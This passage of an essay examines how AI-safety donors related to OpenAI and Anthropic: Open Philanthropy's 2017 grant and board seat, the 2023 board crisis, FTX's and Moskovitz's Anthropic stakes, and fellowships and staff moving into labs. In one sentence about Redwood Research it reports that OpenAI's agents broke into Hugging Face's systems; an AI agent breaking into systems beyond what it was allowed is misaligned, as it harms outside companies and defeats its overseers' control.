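This was a serious conflict of interest, because the view that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs came largely from the technical advisers. The staff also consulted other labs and safety organisations, and they were open about the relationships. But disclosing a conflict does not provide independent judgement. Few people in 2017 could assess OpenAI's prospects, though, and many of them worked there or for a competitor.

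### Karnofsky on the board

Open Philanthropy planned to assess later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and how far the two sides agreed about the risks. Its staff planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, when they would consider renewing the grant.

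The three years ended in 2020. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's page on the grant still showed neither a review nor a renewal, though the staff may have done the review privately. Outsiders can answer the second question, because OpenAI has been at or near the front of the field since 2020, but they mostly lack the information to answer the other two.

In a 2023 online discussion, Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what he could legally share, and he noted that it is hard to prove what any one director has changed. Another participant remembered hearing an Open Philanthropy employee say that Karnofsky's board seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. These claims may well be true, but they are weak evidence because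 neither identifies a specific change.

The best public evidence about the seat comes from emails released in Musk's lawsuit. In 2017 OpenAI's founders realized they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, and they began discussing a for-profit company with Musk. In September Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser close to Musk, sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, she wrote that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered much more money if OpenAI stayed a charity. Karnofsky had made no firm commitment, but Altman mentioned $100 million.

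Zilis was relaying Altman's account of Karnofsky, so the details may be wrong. If it is roughly right, Karnofsky used his vote and the rich donor behind him to defend the charity, as the grant was meant to let him do. But the extra $100 million cannot have arrived, because together with the original $30 million it would have left only $7 million of OpenAI's cash donations for everybody else, and Musk alone gave $38 million.

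The 2017 talks failed because the other founders refused to give Musk control, and OpenAI remained a charity for a while. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control, in which investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit. OpenAI said it had to invest billions in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. Karnofsky was on the board throughout. It is not public whether he came to support the change or opposed it and lost. He was one of five directors in the 2017 tax filing and one of eight by 2020, so he could not have blocked the change alone.

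Amodei and Christiano had each led OpenAI's safety team at some point. Both left after 2020, Christiano to start a research non-profit and Amodei to found Anthropic, a competing lab. Open Philanthropy lost its two closest contacts inside OpenAI. Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, also helped to found Anthropic. In autumn 2021 Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board, citing the potential conflict from this family tie, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed at the start. Loeber could not establish the exact date of the resignation in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Open Philanthropy had kept the seat for more than a year after its three-year grant ended.

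Helen Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021. She had once worked at Open Philanthropy, but OpenAI (2021) introduced her as director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It is unclear whether Karnofsky recommended her. Open Philanthropy apparently had no lasting right to fill the seat.

### The board crisis of November 2023

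Toner's time on the board is the best available test of what a seat there was worth. The tax filing for 2022 lists nine directors. Reid Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left in 2023, and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were three insiders (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora).

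On 17 November 2023, Sutskever joined the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in dismissing Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever changed his mind, and within days Altman was back in charge. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on the new board.

Toner denied the common assumption that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down because of AI risk. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company". The following May, in an interview reported by Hetzner (2024), she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said, for instance, that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Toner was a party to the dispute, so her account may be biased.

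If she was right about ChatGPT, the directors did not know in advance about the most important product launch in the company's history. Open Philanthropy had expected its director to follow events closely through weekly visits. That may have worked in 2017, when OpenAI spent less than $30 million a year and a visitor could know most of the senior people. It is much harder for a part-time director to keep up with a large company whose chief executive does not volunteer information.

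The directors also had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because they could not make the staff stay without him, and OpenAI was worth very little without its staff. Four votes out of six were not enough to control a determined management, so one vote out of eight was never going to give a donor that control. Still, most directors never try to remove anybody. They ask questions, read plans and argue, and the failure in 2023 is little evidence of whether Karnofsky did those things well between 2017 and 2021.

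The grant probably caused very little of this history. OpenAI created its for-profit arm because of the cost of computing, and the one piece of evidence about Karnofsky's attitude suggests he opposed it. Amodei and Christiano had both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, long before Open Philanthropy was involved, and nothing connects their departures with the money. The grant may have played a larger part in the crisis of 2023. Toner's vote was necessary to remove Altman, because three votes out of six would have been a tie. If she owed her seat to Karnofsky, and he owed his to the grant, then the grant supplied one of the four votes against Altman. But OpenAI could easily have chosen her for her knowledge of AI policy.

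Christiano has since returned as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that now controls the company. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Somebody known for worrying about AI risk can evidently get into OpenAI's boardroom without a donor paying for it, though it is less clear that this was true in 2017.

### Would OpenAI have raised the money anyway?

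The dispute is mainly over whether the grant did harm. As Campos and Schiff summarise it, critics say that the money contributed substantially to OpenAI's success, which accelerated AI progress and so leaves less time to make AI safe. Defenders answer that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised the money a little earlier or from somebody else.

Moskovitz is the most prominent defender of the grant. In the 2023 discussion he said he had reread messages from the time and talked with Karnofsky. He almost entirely dismissed the possibility that OpenAI would never have got going without the grant. He thought that if Open Philanthropy had refused, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so turned to investors and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He thought the original donors might also have given more. He remembered Altman's invitation as friendly, with no pressure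 to close a deal. He even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

How large was the grant, then? The answer depends heavily on the comparison.

| Compared with | Amount | The $30 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Donations pledged in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Cash donations OpenAI received | $137 million | 22% |
| Cash donations plus cloud credits and discounts | at least $239 million | at most 13% |
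| First investment round of the for-profit arm, 2019 | over $100 million | under 30% |
| Microsoft's investment, 2019 | $1 billion | 3% |

For the years before 2019, the grant is best compared with OpenAI's cash donations, because OpenAI had little else to pay salaries with. If the instalments arrived evenly, Open Philanthropy provided about 30% of those donations in 2017, 20% in 2018 and 30% in 2019. But they may not have arrived evenly. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, mentions a $20 million gift that an unnamed donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. That amount equals the last two instalments of the grant combined. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, its share was 40% in 2018 and nothing in 2019.

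OpenAI was also short of money. At the end of 2016 it had net assets of $2.6 million, enough for about a month at its 2017 rate of spending. Later in 2017 Musk withheld his funding during the argument over control, and Reid Hoffman stepped in to pay for salaries and operations. This episode gives both sides some support. A charity that needed rescuing would surely have missed $10 million, but Hoffman rescued it quickly, which fits Moskovitz's argument.

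Without the $30 million grant, OpenAI would have lost at most about seven months of work, spread over three years, at its 2018 spending rate of $51.5 million a year. Other funders would very likely have replaced some of the money, which would have made the loss smaller. Some of the grant may also have arrived too late to matter. By the end of 2019, most of the work had moved to the for-profit arm. The charity had cut its spending to $3.3 million that year and held net assets of $30.8 million, slightly more than the entire grant.

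One critic objected that research does not progress at a steady rate, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts the big investors, the chance of at least one success in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. OpenAI would have had a 75% chance with $137 million and a 66% chance with $107 million, the total without the grant. On these invented numbers, the grant adds nine percentage points, which is a lot if the breakthrough set off a race. Moskovitz rejected the comparison. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, a company that did little but research for most of its life, and had watched it raise money several times because investors liked its story and saw smaller milestones along the way.

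He had the stronger argument, mainly because the urn model assumes that nobody else would have paid for the missing draws. But it does show a real weakness in the defence, because raising money "anyway" is a question of how likely a lab is to get it and on what terms. A lab with a month's savings might have accepted worse terms or dropped an expensive experiment. After 2019 the question hardly arises, because Microsoft's first billion was 33 times the grant and OpenAI then thought it would need about $10 billion in total.

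The grant probably brought OpenAI's progress forward by weeks or a few months. Someone who thinks even a short acceleration of AI is terrible may still consider that a bad trade for one vote on a board. In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was a downside, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that without it, a similar company less concerned about the risks would probably have taken its place.

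### The endorsement

The other main complaint is that the grant made OpenAI look safe, which this arithmetic doesn't address. Another donor's $30 million would have bought the same computers, but it wouldn't have come with Open Philanthropy's approval. Many effective altruists looked to the organisation for guidance, and its approval would have sent them much the same message if it had given $3 million or nothing.

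Benjamin Hoffman (2017) made this argument in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, within weeks of the announcement. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the billion that OpenAI supposedly had. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have been selling the seat for something else, and the obvious candidate was "buy-in", public support for its claim to be a safety project. Some people had instead taken the 3% figure to mean that Open Philanthropy had got a bargain.

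The premise was wrong. One reader commented under the post that OpenAI had been pledged a billion dollars but did not necessarily have it yet, and that $30 million might be a significant part of what it could spend. Tax filings later proved her right. Benjamin Hoffman argued that if the grant was large by OpenAI's standards, it was helping to scale up an organisation that he thought increased the danger, and that if the money made little difference, the grant still gave OpenAI an endorsement.

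This dilemma is too simple, because the grant could have mattered somewhat in both ways, and a director's influence could have outweighed the two drawbacks combined. It also assumes that OpenAI was making things worse, which is what he and Open Philanthropy disagreed about.

A better objection from Benjamin Hoffman's readers was that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need Open Philanthropy's endorsement. One reader had never met anybody who took OpenAI's commitment to safety more seriously because of the grant. Hoffman replied that he was worried about newcomers. He thought somebody deciding where to give or work a year later would see OpenAI beside MIRI on Open Philanthropy's list, hear no public criticism, and conclude that the experts agreed.

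That is a prediction about what people believed and where they took jobs. Testing it would mean surveying people who joined OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because they cared about AI risk, and asking what part the grant played in their decision. Without such a survey, there are only guesses. In 2023, a defender of the grant suggested that these employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than the money had. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them were there, and he thought their presence had probably been good on balance. But if the grant was responsible for even a tenth of their effect, the endorsement sped up AI at least as much as the money did.

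The argument came up again in 2024, in a LessWrong thread started by Stephen Fowler. One commenter replied that the board seat showed the grant "was not an endorsement and was instead a partnership". Open Philanthropy's write-up supports calling it a partnership, but that doesn't mean it wasn't also an endorsement. Open Philanthropy said publicly that OpenAI's leaders appeared to be "highly value-aligned with us", and it expected that working with a leading lab would help give safety research more legitimacy. By the same reasoning, being associated with Open Philanthropy could make OpenAI look more careful.

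Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could still partly answer this by publishing any reviews it carried out. Even a short list of decisions that Karnofsky changed would be better evidence than anything either side has produced.

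## Donors as investors in Anthropic

Open Philanthropy never owned any part of OpenAI, so it made no money when OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Moskovitz and several other donors did buy shares in Amodei's new lab, Anthropic. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company's early backers had meant to make AI safer, and some of them now had a fortune tied to one AI company.

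A grant is a gift, and the recipient owes the donor at most a report. An investor gets equity, which is part ownership of the company, and can sell it later for more or less than it cost. When the company issues new shares to raise more money, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage, though their stake may be worth far more. Investors in a start-up also negotiate over rights, such as a vote on the board, a seat as an observer or access to the accounts. These rights are separate from ownership. The largest early investor in Anthropic had non-voting shares, and Karnofsky had a vote at OpenAI even though he owned no part of it.

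Foundations can invest as well as give. In *A grant isn't always the right tool*, Anderson and Brown (2026) argue for program-related investments, in which a US foundation provides loans, equity or other repayable capital for a charitable purpose. The foundation may get the money back and spend it on something else, but only a small fraction of foundations use the method. Moskovitz and Tallinn didn't need it because they were wealthy individuals buying shares in a private company, and nothing obliged them to give the profits away.

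### The 2021 round

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, or first large funding round. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, the investor James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. Anthropic did not say how much each investor put in. The total was four times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and nearly as much as all the cash donations OpenAI ever received.

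Anthropic planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. Amodei said he expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", which left room for products later.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research is the least known of these backers. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* describes it as a Swiss nonprofit, founded in 2019, that had around $200 million in assets when it changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, and its priorities include preventing catastrophic conflict, keeping AI out of the hands of malevolent or fanatical people, and protecting the welfare of AI systems. Because it was a nonprofit from the start, any profit on its shares would stay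 in philanthropy.

Tallinn has said the most about his motives. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups to "displace money that doesn't care". He had already backed DeepMind and sat on its board. He had also offered to support OpenAI's safety research and regularly met Amodei and others there, but he gave OpenAI nothing. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately.

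If a company raising $124 million has more willing investors than it needs, each dollar it takes from Tallinn displaces a dollar from an investor who only wants a return. The company's budget stays the same, but part of the company now belongs to a shareholder who is worried about AI risk and can advise the managers and give his profits to safety work. If the company would otherwise have struggled to fill the round, Tallinn's money instead increases the total spent on building powerful AI. The displacement argument is therefore strongest when the company least needs the investor's money, and Moskovitz makes roughly the same point in defence of the OpenAI grant.

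Tallinn invested in Anthropic despite his concern that one more competitor might speed everybody up. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation".

Tallinn did not want a board seat himself, but he wanted someone on the board who would represent his concerns. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, the former MIRI director, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser held the seat until 2024. This gave Open Philanthropy an employee on Anthropic's board without having paid for the seat, at a company whose president was married to Karnofsky. As with Karnofsky's years at OpenAI, there is no public list of decisions that Muehlhauser changed.

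### FTX

Anthropic's second round, in April 2022, was much larger. The company had about 40 employees and raised $580 million, mostly to build the computing infrastructure for experiments on large models. The lead investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire by founding FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Two of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again.

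FTX and its sister trading firm invested $500 million in Anthropic. That was 86% of the funding round and 71% of all the funding Anthropic had announced up to then. They received non-voting shares amounting to roughly 8% of the company.

Bankman-Fried was also becoming one of the largest donors in the field. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve the long-term future, with AI risk as one of its main causes. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, a pace that Open Philanthropy had taken years to reach.

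In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because the trading firm had been spending their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

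People whom the Future Fund had promised money mostly never received it, and those who had already received money might have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can demand back some payments it made in the two years before it failed, particularly if it was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. A charitable grant fits that description almost perfectly, and the Future Fund was nine months old, so all its grants fell within the two years.

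Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, agreed to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022. Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Smaller grantees had to decide whether to spend money that a court might later order them to return, though some had already spent it on salaries.

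FTX's bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest that June for $452 million. The total of $1.34 billion was 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and it went to FTX's creditors.

At the listing price, the stake would have been worth far more than the estate sold it for. Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024, which would have diluted the stake of nearly 8%, but even if it had shrunk by half, it would have been worth around $60 billion in November 2026. The estate had no way of knowing that, and its job was to repay people who had waited a long time for their money.

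The sale is also awkward for Tallinn's theory. The largest buyer in March 2024 was a company tied to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, which bought about $500 million of the shares. Displacing money that doesn't care only works for as long as the investor keeps the shares. (Whether Bankman-Fried's money ever cared in the relevant sense is a separate matter, and it was largely not his.)

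Anthropic kept the $500 million it had received from FTX, but FTX's failure removed the most likely source of another investment that size. One reader of *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's 2023 statement of why it exists, recalled that the company had begun a limited release of its chatbot Claude about two months after its biggest funder went bankrupt and about a month before Google invested. The reader suspected a connection. Another reader found this suspicion surprising, since Anthropic had plenty of money. The timing fits either view, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the month FTX collapsed, and that alone would have pushed any lab to release its own chatbot.

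### Moskovitz's stake

Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. He and Tuna kept their shares until early 2025, then transferred them to a nonprofit. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on this from the day of Anthropic's listing. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, told the newspaper that they transferred the shares so that they would not personally profit from selling them. He declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would be worth billions of dollars today.

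"Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz told the Times. He said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. The listing was about to give Anthropic more than $80 billion to move faster, over a hundred times what it raised in its first two rounds combined. Even if a few worried donors could displace other investors in 2021, they can't when the company is raising this much.

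Donors who own Anthropic shares probably have little voting power. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Companies create several classes to separate ownership from control, usually to protect the people in charge from other shareholders. This could help safety if it protects managers who want to slow down from shareholders who don't, but it could equally protect managers from a safety-minded shareholder like Moskovitz.

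Transferring the stake deals with the crudest form of the conflict of interest, in which a donor goes easy on a company because he will get richer if it succeeds. I doubt this was ever the main worry about Moskovitz, who had been giving his fortune away for over a decade.

A subtler conflict of interest remains after donors transfer their shares to a nonprofit. If the nonprofit holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares and a new law would cut their value by 10%, the law would cost charity $500 million. A donor could sincerely conclude that the money would save more lives than the law, so the shares can affect people's judgement even if nobody involved is greedy.

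A funder that supports strict regulation can also be suspected of bias, because rules that burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic could raise the value of the shares. Opponents of regulation and opponents of Anthropic can make this same complaint about a shareholder, and he can't easily answer both.

### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving committed to donating any equity it receives from future investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important safety work happens at companies, and that investing lets Coefficient Giving support it on a large scale. But its staff also fund AI policy work and want that work to be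 credibly independent. Giving the shares away at once means that, by default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies they fund.

This arrangement works well because the Against Malaria Foundation has no AI policy that a financial interest could distort, and it can use as much money as anyone is likely to give it. Coefficient Giving still has an indirect interest, since it has supported the charity for 15 years and would need to give it less if the shares did well, but that seems too remote to influence anybody.

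The commitment covers equity that Coefficient Giving receives from now on. It doesn't cover the Anthropic stake, which Moskovitz and Tuna bought themselves and had already passed to the undisclosed nonprofit. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient Giving for advice, according to Stanford PACS, the university's centre for research on philanthropy. The new rule therefore applies to holdings that may never be worth much, and outsiders still know least about the Anthropic stake, which is worth billions. Disclosing the nonprofit's name, whether it still owns the shares and who decides how to spend the proceeds would do more for Coefficient Giving's credibility than the malaria pledge.

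Even a funder with no shares may depend on the companies' success. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on the labs' valuations, because the next wave of donations will come from their shareholders. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a safety group with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's existing grant doesn't support the argument, because Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, made most of his fortune from Facebook, but the argument is hard to dispute for future donations.

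In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He thinks philanthropy should help create the guardrails. The same article calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives, so it matters where the money comes from.

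### Did the investment make AI safer?

The investors hoped that a safety-minded lab at the frontier would change how other labs behave, and they can also argue that the profits will go to good causes.

The best evidence on whether Anthropic influenced industry norms is the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Competitors could hardly call the idea impractical once a rival had adopted it. However, Christiano's Alignment Research Center had already been promoting such policies to several labs, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety plans before its AI summit in November 2023. Similar frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic,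 though perhaps later and in a weaker form. Critics add that Anthropic has since dropped some of its original promises, such as defining the next level of safeguards before training models that need the current one.

In 2023, Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. If so, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's decision delayed the arrival of popular chatbots by a few months at most.

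The investors' record of donating their profits is fairly good so far. Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 and now says it deploys up to $100 million a year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* treats this as $100 million of planned donations for 2026, but Macroscopic's figure is a maximum and includes investments. The bulletin also lists $20–40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mostly Tallinn's money.

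Good Ventures is giving faster too. Eleven days after the listing, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a large increase in Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures' support for global health, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid attributed the increase mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster, and expected more money from Good Ventures in the coming years. He did not mention Anthropic shares. If they are part of the explanation, an investment meant to make AI safer is largely funding work on malaria. That may be an excellent result, but raising money for global health would be a strange reason to have funded an AI lab.

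The critics' first charge, that the donors added a competitor, is plainly true. Anthropic is one of the leading labs, and by 2023 it was telling potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch. It is difficult to see that as an attempt to reduce competition. How much the donors contributed to Anthropic's rise is uncertain. Amodei's team had helped build GPT-3, Schmidt was willing to invest in 2021, and Google put in $300 million soon after FTX failed, so the first round would probably have filled without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried is the investor most likely to have sped Anthropic up, because it is much less clear who else would have given a company of 40 people $500 million in April 2022, before ChatGPT had shown that such models could make money.

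The second charge is that owning shares gave funders a reason not to oppose the company. The critics' evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Tallinn's FLI organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he publicly complained that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company doesn't sign petitions. Tallinn said that his plan had failed, that he was not sure anyone should be building such systems, and that governments should cap the computing power used to train them. Such a cap would have hurt his investment. Moskovitz was nearly as blunt in a 2026 statement, though by then he had given his shares away.

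However, both men spoke up after the money had been spent, and Tallinn still described Anthropic as far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. Some critics want investors like him to publish their doubts about a company before buying shares, so that engineers considering jobs there can take them into account. Tallinn, who led the round, could easily have done this in 2021. He already had the doubt about proliferation, and people deciding whether to join Anthropic might have wanted to hear it from him.

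The public statements of two outspoken billionaires are also little evidence of which grants funders quietly decided against. If a foundation avoided funding campaigns against Anthropic, there would be no record of it. It might also have had good reasons, such as its staff believing that Anthropic was the best of the labs and a poor target. Because the donors hold Anthropic shares, even the people making the decision would find it hard to tell whether it was based on such reasons or on the donors' financial interest.

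## Careers that link funders and labs

AI risk donors also pay for career advice and training. The labs hire some of the participants, who may then influence the labs' decisions. Some of the funders' own senior staff have joined the labs too.

### Training that donors pay for

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has funded heavily, encourages people to work on AI risk, and its job board has listed positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who follow this advice often do a fellowship next, and some fellowships lead to jobs in government. MATS, the best-known research programme, has also received Open Philanthropy funding and draws many of its mentors from the labs.

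For its summer 2026 programme, MATS offered 12 weeks of supervised research in Berkeley, London or remotely. Fellows would get a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals and travel, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, non-profits and the British government's AI Security Institute. Lab researchers can therefore assess possible recruits for three months at a charity's expense. A cohort has about 120 fellows, so stipends and computing alone cost around $3.2 million.

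MATS now runs three cohorts a year. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists a stipend of $5,000 a month for each fellow and a computing budget of $8,000 a month.

MATS had trained 446 people by the time it advertised the summer programme. It said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. MATS gave the same percentages in a notice to a research mailing list, but only for alumni who graduated before 2025.

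The 80% figure counts a safety researcher at Anthropic and one at a small non-profit in the same way, so it doesn't show how many alumni went to labs. It also doesn't show what MATS changed, since people who compete for a place on a safety fellowship would often have found safety work without it. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni what they thought the programme had done for them, but only 123 replied, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes the sample as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

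*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes a 2024 survey in which three graduates who had finished before the winter of 2023–24 said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Two of them were at Anthropic and mentioned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one combined it with alignment. The number is small, but a donor who pays for someone's training has no say over which team they join or whether they change teams later.

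### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky stopped helping to run Open Philanthropy in July 2023 and left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024) quotes his plans to study which AI capabilities might increase the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch early signs of them, and what protections they would require. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky said this continued more than a year's work designing and promoting a safety framework. He liked Carnegie partly because its network was well outside his own.

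In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which had published a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, 16 months earlier.

While still at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky disclosed in his public writing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Berger's announcement mentions neither Anthropic nor any decisions Karnofsky had to stay out of because of a conflict of interest. Even strict recusal might have had little effect. Berger credited Karnofsky with doing far more than anybody else to establish Open Philanthropy's institutional views, so his colleagues would have brought many of those views to the decisions he sat out.

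The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and came to lead the team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI giving about how soon transformative AI might come, how quickly it would improve, how much it would change the world and how badly it could go wrong. He left on 31 October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic about two weeks later to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave and what it should value.

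In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) published the terms he had agreed with Anthropic. They are unusually clear, but they cover what he says in public, not money. Anthropic must approve anything he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated on his plans for writing about AI. He said that finding he could no longer write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

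One reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting equity, when someone helping to decide how Claude should behave might one day have to conclude that releasing it was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but gave several reasons for taking the shares anyway, including the good he could do by donating and his own security, freedom and family. He planned to keep them for now and give them up later if his role or his thinking changed. An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected his own decisions, and that his colleagues, his status and his wish not to hurt people's feelings biased him much more. That may be true, but those other biases don't remove the financial one. Anthropic's listing a year later will also have made the sums much bigger than those Carlsmith was weighing.

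### The case for working at a lab

Carlsmith was not certain he should go. He acknowledged a good objection to the particular job, that most of the danger probably comes from AI systems that don't follow their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. But he thought the work suited him, and after years of writing about labs from outside, he expected to learn a lot by working at one.

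Most of the post deals with whether people worried about AI risk should work at these companies at all. The basic objection is that frontier labs do more harm than good, by speeding up a race towards systems nobody can control, and that good people shouldn't strengthen them. Carlsmith replied that labs can do some valuable things better than anybody else. They can study the most advanced models and share the results, show the public alarming behaviour, set standards for competitors, and lend credibility to calls for regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and he felt worse when he imagined the world without it. (He noted that this exercise can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would all be doing something else.)

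He then argued that the answer need not decide whether to join. An extra employee normally helps a company do more of what it already does, so joining a harmful company is harmful by default. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thought some safety researchers he knew were right to work at places he considered worse than Anthropic.

The second argument is better because it doesn't depend on a verdict about Anthropic that nobody can make with confidence. Carlsmith himself pointed out a weakness in the first, which is that he was wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing when that would seriously hurt its business. If he is right, insiders can mostly count on Anthropic to do the right thing only when it would do the business little harm, and those are not the cases where the race does its damage.

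Another objection is that restraining AI development everywhere is the most important task, and that people should work on it from outside companies because companies will resist. Carlsmith agreed that some restraint was extremely important, but answered that a pause only gives people time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He added that labs can also help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

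He conceded more on the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could produce groupthink, discourage people from criticising the company and leave everybody exposed to the same failure. He thought the concern was real and that he was adding to the problem.

He also worried that his move would look like an endorsement, as critics had said of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, so he explained his reservations. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He thought the only viable justification for trying was that somebody else would otherwise do it.

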